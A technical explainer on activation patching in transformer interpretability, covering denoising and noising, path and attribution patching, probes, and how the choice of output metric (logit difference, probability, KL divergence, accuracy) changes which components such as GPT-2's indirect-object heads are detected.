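# Activation Patching and the Choice of Metric: Separating the Parts of a Mechanism in a Neural Network

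## How activation patching is run

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network cause a particular behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input and saves its internal states, then runs it on a second input and replaces one internal state during that run with the corresponding saved one. If the behaviour changes, that state affects it. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what algorithm a trained network carries out. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for the technique, including causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation.

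Researchers compare patches using a metric, a number that measures how much the network's behaviour changes. Most experiments compute it from the network's final answer. But that answer depends on a chain of steps, and disturbing any one of them can change it. The choice of metric therefore determines which causal question researchers can answer with a patch.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. From then on every position in the text has a running total called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as simply the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. For position $i$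 and layer $l$:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream, $a$ is what the attention layer adds and $m$ is what the MLP layer adds.

An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, and only these heads move information between positions. Each head computes a "query" at the current position and a "key" at every position it can read from. The match between query and key sets the attention weights, which sum to one. The head then adds up the "value" vectors from those positions, scaled by the weights, and writes the result into the current position's stream. A patch can disturb where a head reads from or what it copies, since the weights and values are computed separately. An MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, a small network of neurons) processes each position separately.

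After the last layer, the network converts the stream at the final position into one raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. A common metric is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. A component here is any part of the network whose output a researcher can replace, such as a head, an MLP layer or a learned feature. Because the stream is a sum, each component adds its own amount to the logit difference, although a normalisation step rescales the total.

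### The three runs

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the standard procedure with a pair of landmarks.

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", for which the answer is "Paris", and the researcher saves its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records the output.
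3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, except that one component's output takes its saved value from the Eiffel Tower run. Everything downstream recomputes as normal.

If the model outputs "Paris" in the third run but not in the second, the patched component matters for producing that answer. The researcher repeats the third run for each component of interest to map the effects across the model.

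In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) borrowed the idea of a mediator from causal inference. They kept the prompt "The nurse said that", set a neuron to the value it takes when "man" replaces "nurse", and measured how the model's preference between "he" and "she" shifted. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) used interchange interventions to test whether a network follows a hypothesised algorithm. If some location in a network that adds three numbers holds the sum of the first two, then copying its state from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3) should produce 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing, which scrambles the subject of a factual prompt with random noise and then restores clean states one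 at a time.

### Denoising and noising

The three runs above make up denoising, in which the researcher puts clean states into the corrupted run to test whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. In noising, the researcher puts corrupted states into the clean run to test whether the component is necessary to maintain it. The two methods can identify different components.

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain why denoising and noising can give different results. Suppose component C produces the right output only if both A and B are in their clean state. Denoising A alone doesn't restore the behaviour, because B is still corrupted, but noising either one breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of A and B, denoising either one restores the behaviour, and noising either one leaves it intact because the other is still clean.

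Their toy model, which completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", illustrates the first case. One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". When the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, while denoising identifies only the neuron. The neuron's saved activation already reflects everything upstream, so once it is restored, the head's state no longer matters. A strong denoising result for a late component is therefore not evidence that earlier components are unused.

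### Recovery

Raw effects depend on how far apart the clean and corrupted runs were to begin with, so researchers often normalise them:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

Each term is the value of the metric in that run. A value of 0 means the patched run is no better than the corrupted one, and 1 means it matches the clean run. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same fraction as a percentage and uses the probability of the correct answer as the metric.

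Meng and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 factual statements. Scrambling the subject lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the residual stream at layer 15 over the subject's last token raised it by an average of 8.7 points. The ratio of these averages, 8.7 / 18.6, gives a recovery of about 0.47. In a noising experiment the fraction has the same form, but it measures how much of the clean behaviour survives, so a low value marks an important component.

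Values below 0 or above 1 are legitimate, because some components push against the correct answer. Denoising one of these components can drive the metric below its corrupted value, which gives a negative recovery. Noising it in the clean run removes its opposition and gives a value above 1. This makes it harder to evaluate a circuit, meaning a subset of components and connections said to carry out a behaviour. A circuit that includes half of the helpful components and none of the opposing ones can appear to recover the whole behaviour or more, a problem Heimersheim and Nanda call unsolved.

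Scores in the middle of the scale can also mislead. If the clean logit difference is +3 and the corrupted one is −3, a patch that only removes the model's preference between the two answers gives a logit difference of 0, which counts as a recovery of 0.5.

### The indirect object task

Much of the evidence about patching comes from one small task in one small model. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small does this. The model has 12 layers of 12 heads each, and a label such as 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero. Over 100,000 examples, the indirect object's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the subject's, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026)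 still uses the task, partly because the right answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score.

A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the repeated one, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues traced this algorithm to 26 attention heads in seven groups.

| Group | Main heads | Job on this prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about "John" to the word just after the first "John" |
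| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and write its position |
| Induction | two main heads | At the second "John", find the word after the first by way of the Previous Token Heads, and signal the repetition and its position |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry that signal from the second "John" to the final position, where it turns the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
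| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final position, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend as the Name Movers do, but lower the logit of the name |
| Backup Name Mover | eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Take over the copying when the Name Movers are out of action |

The evidence is better for some rows than for others. It is strong for the Name Movers. In a test that simulated full attention to a name, each of these heads put that name among its top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads, the paper lists checks that were skipped for lack of time. The suggestion that the Negative Name Movers hedge to limit the loss from confident mistakes is a guess.

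Wang and colleagues found the Backup Name Movers by accident. They knocked out all three Name Movers at once, replacing the heads' outputs with averages over sentences with three unrelated names, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads changed their behaviour to compensate. This is an example of the either-will-do gate in a real network, and it means that a small noising effect can't by itself show that a component is unimportant.

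### What the altered prompt selects

Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. Whatever the prompts share produces the same states in both runs, and swapping identical states has no effect. Researchers therefore choose what to trace when they choose how to alter the prompt.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that handle the landmark and recall where it is. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates where the model represents the language of the prompt, since the landmark and the fact about it stay the same. Patching between two prompts about the same landmark, one ending in "the city of" and the other in "the country of", locates what determines which attribute the model retrieves. None of these pairs would show how the model represents that the sentence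 is a statement about a location, because that never varies.

Wang and colleagues showed how large the consequences are. They took the combined output of the four S-Inhibition Heads from runs on various altered prompts, patched it into the clean run, and each time measured the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The table uses shortened prompts to represent their datasets.

| Source of the S-Inhibition output | What differs from the clean prompt | Logit difference after the patch |
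|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … John | nothing | 3.55 |
| Alice and Bob … Alice | the names | 2.45 |
| Mary and John … Mary | which name repeats, but not its position | 1.77 |
| Mary and John … John | the position of the repeated name | −0.99 |
| Bob and Alice … Alice | the names and the position | −1.96 |
| John and Mary … Mary | which name repeats and its position | −3.16 |

The heads carry two signals, the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first appeared, and the position signal is stronger. Someone who ran only the experiment in the second row would conclude that these heads are moderately important. In the last row, the altered prompt should score about −3.55 without patching, by symmetry, so patching four heads moves the model about 95% of the way from one answer to the other.

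In the fourth row, "Mary" is the right answer to both prompts, so the clean and corrupted runs score about the same and the denominator of recovery is near zero. The patch still flips the answer. An altered prompt can therefore expose a step in the behaviour without breaking the behaviour, but the effect then has to be reported in logits.

Meng and colleagues corrupted their prompts by adding random noise to the subject's embeddings instead of using a second sentence, which is convenient because nobody has to write a matching prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared the two approaches on factual recall in GPT-2 XL and found that a peak around layer 16 was clear with noise but barely visible when they swapped in another subject. Across settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that don't occur in ordinary use, and they recommend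 swapping tokens instead. Noise is still used, for instance in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*.

### Path patching

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of the component. If head A changes the answer, it may do so directly or only through a later head B, and an ordinary patch doesn't distinguish the two. Path patching does, by sending the altered activation only along chosen paths.

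In the version that Wang and colleagues introduced, the researcher picks a sending head and a receiver, such as the query input of a later head, and saves the model's states on both prompts. The researcher then runs the original prompt with the sender set to its value from the altered prompt and every other head frozen at its original value, while the MLP layers recompute, and records the resulting value at the receiver. Finally, the researcher runs the original prompt again with the receiver set to that recorded value, lets everything after it recompute, and measures the metric.

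They used this method to work backwards through the circuit. With the final output as receiver, patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 greatly increased it. With the Name Movers' queries as receiver, they found the S-Inhibition Heads. They used the logit difference as the metric throughout and told the stages apart by restricting the patch to particular routes.

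Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalised the method to any set of routes. Take a two-layer network in which each layer adds its output to a running sum. Written out in full, with a separate label for each place where the input $x$ enters, it computes

$$f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

All four labels normally hold the same input. To test whether the second layer uses the first layer's output, one feeds the altered input to $x_3$ alone. If the result barely changes, that route is unimportant. A hypothesis about which routes matter is scored by the "proportion explained". The score is 100% if the hypothesis reproduces the original outputs exactly, and it can fall below 0% if the hypothesis does worse than treating all the routes as irrelevant. In a small attention-only model, the standard minimal account of induction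 heads scored 28.2%. Allowing some more routes, mostly through heads that attend to their own position, raised the score to 48.6%.

### Attribution patching

Each patch requires a full run of the model, and there can be many patches to run. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron-and-position pairs in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

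Attribution patching replaces all of these runs with an estimate. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, treats the metric as a locally linear function of each internal state:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (\text{clean state} - \text{corrupted state}) \cdot \text{gradient of the metric}$$

The gradient, taken in the corrupted run, gives the rate at which the metric changes with each element of the state. Two forward passes supply the states, and one backward pass supplies every gradient. Nanda estimates that this takes 30,000 times less compute than patching each head at each position in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. The approximation is decent for small pieces, such as the output of one head, but bad for an entire residual stream.

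It makes sense to use the estimate as a filter. Kramár and colleagues rank components by the estimate, then run real patches on the top-ranked ones to remove false positives. This check misses important components that the estimate wrongly puts near zero, and they identify two ways this happens. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses a variant that scores connections, because direct patching across a whole dataset is too slow.

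The metric affects the scores more directly here than in ordinary patching, because every score is calculated from the metric's gradient. A different metric needs a new backward pass and may rank the components differently. Accuracy can't be used as the metric, because a count of right and wrong answers has no useful gradient.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal states. For example, a researcher could collect the residual stream at the second name in many sentences and train a probe to tell whether that name had already occurred. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the states contain that information in a form the probe can extract.

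The network may not use the information that a probe finds in it. Vig and colleagues warn that the information may be there by coincidence, and Geiger and colleagues construct a simple network in which a probe finds information that, by design, has no effect on the output.

Patching and probing can work together, though. The patch intervenes on the network, and the probe measures the effect inside it, before the answer forms. Heimersheim and Nanda mention this as an option alongside the usual output metrics, as well as measuring how strongly a key neuron activates or how much a Name Mover head attends to the indirect object. The last of these metrics captures a patch's effect on the Name Mover's attention, regardless of whether the answer changes.

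## A two-step example of why the metric matters

Researchers rarely know in advance what each component of a real network does, which makes it hard to check whether a patching result is right. An invented model avoids this problem. Suppose a model reads a message and has to label it "flag" or "pass". Component D writes a signal $d$, which is 1 if the message mentions a price and 0 otherwise. Component G writes a signal $g$, which is 1 if the prompt contains an instruction to flag prices and 0 otherwise. Neither component reads the other's output. The metric is the logit of "flag" minus the logit of "pass":

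$$y = 4 \times d \times g$$

The clean prompt contains both the instruction and a price, so $d = g = 1$ and $y = 4$. The corrupted prompt contains neither, so $d = g = y = 0$. The model needs D to detect the price. It can detect the price without G, but it needs G to be disposed to act on it. The table shows the result of every patch and the model's two internal signals.

| Run | Readout of $d$ | Readout of $g$ | Output $y$ |
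|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoise D | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoise G | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Denoise both | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Noise D | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Noise G | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Denoising either component alone recovers nothing, and noising either one removes the full 4 points. Running both directions doesn't separate D from G, because denoising D and noising G leave the model in the same state, with $d = 1$ and $g = 0$. If the researcher records only $y$, no combination of patches between these two prompts can distinguish them. The formula stays the same when $d$ and $g$ are swapped, so any patching result for D can also be obtained for G.

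The readouts separate D from G. Denoising D moves the readout of $d$ from 0 to 1 and leaves the readout of $g$ at 0, while denoising G does the reverse. This is expected here because patching D sets $d$ directly, but it would be useful in a real network, where the researcher would sweep over hundreds of components without knowing which of them writes $d$. The readout would identify that component, provided the researcher has a reliable way to read $d$.

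Scores like the zeros in the table also occur in real models. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that GPT-2's Duplicate Token and Previous Token Heads score near zero under denoising because their importance depends on other heads being active.

Comparing the two directions does show how components combine. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this comparison to sort connections into AND gates, OR gates and a third type, in which the contributions add up. This method would correctly place D and G at the inputs of an AND gate, but it wouldn't show which of them detects the price. The paper also reports that AND gates in language models often join paths with different functions, whereas OR gates typically join backup paths for the same function. Not knowing what each input does is therefore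 a bigger problem at AND gates.

### A chain, and a component that raises both answers

Two components can also be in series. D writes $d$, a later component S copies it as $s$, and the output is $y = 4s$. Denoising D gives 4 because S then copies the clean signal, and denoising S also gives 4. Noising either one lowers the output by 4. The output metric again gives the two components identical scores.

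Readouts before and after S show the order of D and S, because denoising D moves both readouts, while denoising S moves only the one after S. Path patching could also show the order. If the researcher restores D but holds S at its corrupted value, $y$ stays at 0, whereas restoring S with D still corrupted gives $y = 4$. In a chain, then, internal readouts are convenient but not necessary, because the output metric can supply the same information with extra patches.

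To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to choose an option and give its letter. To study the order of these steps in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained probes to identify the winning option. They then shuffled the letters without moving the answer texts, so that an option's position no longer determined its letter. Right after the last option, the probes could identify the winner's position but not its letter, and just before the answer the reverse was true. This suggests that the models choose first and look up the letter later. The causal evidence is weaker, because patching the probed signal right after the last option had a negligible effect on the answer.

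A different problem arises when a component raises both candidate answers equally, because its effects on the two logits cancel in the logit difference $y$. Suppose all of $4dg$ in the original model goes to the "flag" logit, and a new component B adds 2 to both the "flag" and "pass" logits when the prompt asks for a label, which only the clean prompt does. Denoising B raises both logits from 0 to 2, so $y$ stays at 0. Noising B lowers the "flag" logit from 6 to 4 and the "pass" logit from 2 to 0, so $y$ stays at 4.

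Heimersheim and Nanda count this as an advantage in the indirect object task, because the logit difference leaves out components that only predict that some name comes next. This helps when studying how the model picks "Mary" over "John", but those components are the ones to look for when studying how the model predicts that a name comes next.

### Which components can move a metric

Most of these results follow from a general rule. Patching a component can change a metric only if the component is upstream of the point where the researcher measures it. Every upstream component with an active route to that point will change the metric, whatever its function. A route is active if the other components along it are in states that let the change through. Noising D has an effect because the route from D to the output is active when $g = 1$, and denoising D has none because the route is closed when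 $g = 0$.

The upstream requirement follows from what an intervention is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill whose flame equals the gas level times the igniter, the same form as $d \times g$. If the gas is on high and someone sets the flame to low by other means, they override that equation and leave the others unchanged. The meat comes out rare, but the gas stays on high, because the change affects only what comes after the flame. A transformer also computes in one direction, so patching G can't affect a readout that doesn't depend on G.

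The claim that every component with an active route moves the metric has exceptions. B has an active route to each logit, but its two effects cancel in the difference. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) discusses an example from philosophy with the same structure. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, yet the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, an early component can change an important later one without changing the answer. Mueller expects this to be common in neural networks, where there are usually many routes between any two components. Backup components, such as the Backup Name Movers, are another exception.

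Measuring effects at an earlier point in the network, rather than at the output, can reveal components that the output metric misses. Mueller started from an existing circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small language model. The circuit included a learned feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but it showed nothing feeding into that feature. Mueller reran the same method with the feature's activation as the metric instead of the logit difference. The new circuit contained a chain from layer 0 features for specific numbers, through layer 1 features for sequences of numbers in any order, to layer 2 features for increasing sequences.

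Mueller calls this single case an anecdote, but only the metric changed. The new circuit also included features that respond to numbers inside citations. Mueller suspects that these reflect the many citations in the dataset rather than how the model continues sequences in general. A readout close to one step will detect whatever feeds that step, even if it has little to do with the behaviour under study.

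### Changing the prompt instead

There is a good case for keeping the output metric and writing a better altered prompt. Suppose the researcher keeps the instruction to flag prices in both prompts and removes only the price. The corrupted run then has $d = 0$ and $g = 1$. Denoising D raises $y$ from 0 to 4 and noising D lowers it from 4 to 0, while patching G has no effect because $g$ is the same in both runs. The output metric therefore identifies only D. An altered prompt that keeps the price and drops the instruction would identify only G. Using two altered prompts with one output metric separates D from G, just as using one altered prompt with two readouts does, but it doesn't require a probe, which could be misleading.

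Heimersheim and Nanda recommend this approach for their "Nobel Peace" toy model, where replacing only "Nobel" or only "Peace" shows which component depends on which word. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) likewise write in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the metric, like the altered prompt, defines the task.

The most impressive example comes from Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, who studied how models look up facts stated in the prompt. Their original prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. In the altered prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. They copied the state at the final position from the altered run into the original run. Each hypothesis about what that state contains predicts a different answer:

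- If it contains the position of the relevant clause, the model should answer "jam", the item in the second clause of the original prompt.
- If it contains the name in the question, the model should answer "ale", which is what Ann loves in the original prompt.
- If it contains a pointer to the answer word, the model should answer "pie".
- If the patch has no effect, the model should still answer "tea".

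The ordinary output is therefore enough to separate three mechanisms. With 20 clauses in the prompt, Gemma 2 2B relied almost entirely on position for the first and last clauses, but position accounted for only about 20% of its behaviour for clauses in the middle.

Even this design couldn't show whether the copied state contained a pointer to the answer or the answer itself, because the model would say "pie" either way. To find out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used another altered prompt, in which Ann loves cod, a word that appears nowhere in the original. A pointer to "cod" would have nothing to point to, but a copied answer would still come out as "cod". The model didn't answer "cod" when they patched the layer just before retrieval, but it did when they patched the next layer. These results showed, without an internal readout, that the earlier state held a pointer and the later one held the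 answer.

Prompts like these exist when the text can vary one step while the other stays fixed. That's easy in the invented model, because the price and the instruction are different words. But if G reads D, so that detecting a price creates the disposition to flag it, no prompt can produce $d = 0$ and $g = 1$. Varying one step alone may also be impractical if every wording that changes one signal also changes the other.

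Training could also fix $g$ at 1 on every prompt. Then a new metric wouldn't help either, since patching G would always replace its state with an identical one. The researcher would have to change G another way, such as by setting its output to zero.

When suitable prompts exist, it makes sense to try them first. Internal readouts are most useful when one step happens only because of another.

### Conflicting demonstrations

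Resolving a conflict is a step of this kind, because a model can only do it when its input contains a conflict. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) studies what happens when one worked example in a prompt contradicts the others. In one task, the model has to work out which operation a question mark stands for. Examples such as "8 ? 6 = 14" and "3 ? 5 = 8" point to addition, but one corrupted example, "7 ? 2 = 5", points to subtraction.

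One corrupted example lowered accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points across two tasks and four models. When the corruption changed Qwen3 4B's answer from right to wrong on the arithmetic task, the new answer followed the corrupted operation 81% of the time.

Jiao and colleagues trace these errors to two groups of attention heads, which they call Vulnerability Heads and Susceptible Heads. Vulnerability Heads are mostly in early and middle layers. They attend heavily to particular examples and change their output a lot when those examples are corrupted. Susceptible Heads are mostly in late layers and lose the most support for the correct operation over the corrupted one. Accuracy alone doesn't separate the two groups well. In Qwen3 0.6B, masking the top ten Vulnerability Heads improved accuracy on corrupted prompts by 8.5% in relative terms, and masking the top ten Susceptible Heads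 improved it by 8.2%. Masking ten random heads lowered it by 4.7%.

Jiao and colleagues decided against using activation patching to find the Susceptible Heads, although their setup already had the matching clean and corrupted prompts that patching uses. Copying clean states into the early heads, which encode the conflict, removes the conflict before it reaches the late heads. The answer recovers, and the early heads look as if they had resolved the conflict. Jiao and colleagues instead calculated how much each head's output directly adds to the logits. This measure leaves out any effect a head has through later heads.

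Their objection holds for patches scored by the final answer, which is downstream of both groups, but one can still intervene on the early heads and measure the effect at the late ones. Jiao and colleagues do something close to this themselves, using masking instead of patching. In Qwen3 4B, masking the Vulnerability Heads reduced the top Susceptible Heads' susceptibility scores significantly more than masking random heads did. This is evidence that the early heads feed the late ones, though it comes from a case study of one model on the arithmetic task.

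## Experiments that compare metrics taken from the model's answer

An output metric turns the model's scores for its whole vocabulary into one number. A patch that looks important under one metric can look negligible under another. Much of the current advice on choosing a metric comes from Zhang and Nanda's 2023 experimental paper and Heimersheim and Nanda's 2024 practical guide, which both recommend the logit difference.

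### Five output metrics

Write $z_k$ for the logit of token $k$ and $p_k$ for its probability, so that $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. If $r$ is the correct token and $r'$ the chosen wrong one, the usual metrics are:

- the probability of the correct token, $p_r$
- its log probability, $\log p_r$
- the logit difference, $z_r - z_{r'}$, which equals $\log p_r - \log p_{r'}$ because the two probabilities share a denominator
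- the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the clean run, $\sum_k p_k^{\text{clean}} \log (p_k^{\text{clean}} / p_k)$, which is 0 when the two runs give the same probabilities and grows as they move apart
- top-answer accuracy, the share of prompts on which the correct token has the highest logit

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and a patch adds 2 to the correct token's logit and leaves the other logit unchanged. The table shows how the scores depend on the model's output before the patch.

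| Probability before and after | Change in probability | Change in log probability | Change in logit difference | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% → 7% | +6 points | +1.94 | +2 | still wrong |
| 30% → 76% | +46 points | +0.93 | +2 | becomes right |
| 98% → 99.7% | +1.7 points | +0.02 | +2 | already right |

Only the logit difference gives the same patch the same score regardless of how likely the correct answer was before patching. Probability gives the most weight to patches applied when the correct answer's probability is in the middle of its range. Log probability works well when that probability is low but saturates once the model favours the correct answer. Accuracy changes only when a patch changes whether the correct answer ranks first.

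Heimersheim and Nanda show the same effects with a prompt about the Eiffel Tower in GPT-2 medium. Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference appears as a jump in probability, and log probability then levels off. The rank of the correct token jumps around layer 15, when its logit overtakes those of the last competing tokens, and doesn't reflect the other changes. When many components each contribute a little, accuracy can therefore attribute the whole effect to the one that changes the answer. They still consider accuracy suitable for the final check on a proposed circuit, which tests whether the model gets the answer right.

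KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a wrong answer. However, it also picks up changes among tokens unrelated to the task. It is insensitive to small disturbances too, because if two distributions differ by a small relative amount $\delta$, the divergence is typically proportional to $\delta^2$, so halving $\delta$ cuts the score to about a quarter.

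Such small values are also hard to compute. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the KL functions in the machine-learning library PyTorch. These functions compute a tiny number by adding and subtracting much larger ones, so rounding errors can be larger than the result and even make it negative, which is mathematically impossible for a KL divergence. The errors affected 19% to 59% of the scores for connections in GPT-2 circuits and nearly vanished with corrected code. They are worst when the two distributions are almost identical, so KL divergence is least reliable for ranking weak components.

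### The case for the logit difference

Heimersheim and Nanda base their argument on the fact that each component adds its own amount to the logit difference. For example, a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 adds 1 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" whatever the other components do, but its effect on the probability of "Mary" depends on how confident the model already was. They consider logits closer to how a transformer works, since a component can easily add a fixed amount to the logit difference but can't easily add 20 percentage points to a probability.

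The other argument for the logit difference is that a boost shared by both answers cancels out, as with component B in the invented model. Zhang and Nanda give the example of a head that raises the logits of all names and so doesn't help distinguish between them.

Additivity is only approximate. Heimersheim and Nanda acknowledge that it fails when a component's output depends on what earlier components have already contributed, as it does for backup heads. They recommend computing many metrics, because each takes little compute once the model has run and agreement between them is stronger evidence than any single metric. They trust the logit difference most when the metrics disagree.

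The logit difference also has no ceiling, so a patch can overshoot. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied patches that copy only one learned direction of an internal state. On movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching this direction moved the logit difference three times as far as replacing the entire input did. They proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of the perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole state. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the logit difference the other way.

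Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of the whole input, instead of training it to favour the new answer as strongly as possible. A larger effect on the logit difference is therefore not by itself better evidence that the patched part carries the relevant information. Accuracy would hide the problem, because once the answer has flipped, a further shift towards the new answer does not change accuracy.

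### Factual recall in GPT-2 XL

Zhang and Nanda compared the metrics on models of the GPT-2 era, the largest of which, GPT-J, has 6 billion parameters. In one experiment, they revisited the claim by Meng and colleagues that GPT-2 XL retrieves a fact while processing the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of factual prompts and restored the MLP outputs of five adjacent layers at a time, at every token position. They then summed the effects over all layers and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens.

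| Corruption method | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the subject with another | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Adding Gaussian noise to the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With token replacement, the last subject token has a much larger effect than the other position when measured by probability, but only a slightly larger one when measured by logit difference. With noise, which position has the larger effect depends on the metric. The choice of metric matters slightly more here than the choice of corruption method. Changing only the metric changes the ratio between the two positions' effects by a factor of 3.5 or 2.3, depending on the corruption method, while changing only the corruption method changes it by a factor of 2.5 or 1.6, depending on the metric.

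Nobody knows the true ratio, so these numbers don't establish which metric is right. The gap may arise because probability changes most steeply in the middle of its range. If restoring the last subject token moves the probability past the middle and restoring a middle token doesn't, probability will exaggerate the difference between them. Zhang and Nanda found the same tendency in GPT-J.

### How probability missed a head

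The experiments on the indirect object task give a clearer reason to avoid probability, because their results can be checked against earlier work by Wang and colleagues. Zhang and Nanda took 500 prompts like the one about John and Mary and replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which changes the correct answer from "Mary" to "John". They then restored the clean output of one attention head at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads.

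With the logit difference, they detected both Negative Name Movers, 10.7 and 11.10, the heads that push against the correct name. With probability, they missed 11.10. In the corrupted run, "Mary" had an average probability of only 0.03. Since a probability can't be negative, even a head that removed all of it would score −0.03. The mean effect was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, so the detection line was

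$$0.003 - 2 \times 0.015 = -0.027$$

A head therefore had to remove 90% of the remaining probability to be detected. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, meaning it removed about 73%. This fall from 0.03 to 0.008 is large on a logarithmic scale, equivalent to a fall from 0.75 to 0.20.

Whether probability detects the opposing heads depends on how the prompt is corrupted. Adding noise to the second "John" leaves "Mary" with a probability of 0.13, and probability then detects both heads. Replacing all three names with unrelated ones lowers the probability of "Mary" to 0.0005, and probability then detects neither head, although the logit difference still can. Zhang and Nanda tested only denoising. A noising experiment starts from the clean run, where "Mary" has a probability of 0.48, so the probability should be able to rise when an opposing head stops working.

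### The effect of the altered token

Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with a different corruption, in which they replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with random names and kept the second "John". The table shows what they detected with token replacement.

| Replaced names | Metric | Helpful heads | Opposing heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
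| Second "John" | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Second "John" | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| First "John" and "Mary" | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| First "John" and "Mary" | Probability | 9.9 | none |
| First "John" and "Mary" | KL divergence | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | none |

Changing which names are replaced produces a mostly different list of heads, while changing the metric only drops some. Replacing the second "John" reveals an Induction Head and three S-Inhibition Heads, which identify the name to avoid. Replacing the other two names reveals all three Name Movers, which copy the answer, but none of the heads that direct them. If the altered prompt doesn't test the step of interest, changing the metric won't reveal it.

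The results also depend on the corruption method. With noise on the second "John", probability and KL divergence no longer detect heads 8.10 and 9.9. They also mark head 0.10 as harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that this Duplicate Token Head helps with the task. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise breaks head 0.10, because noise reaches the early layers most directly.

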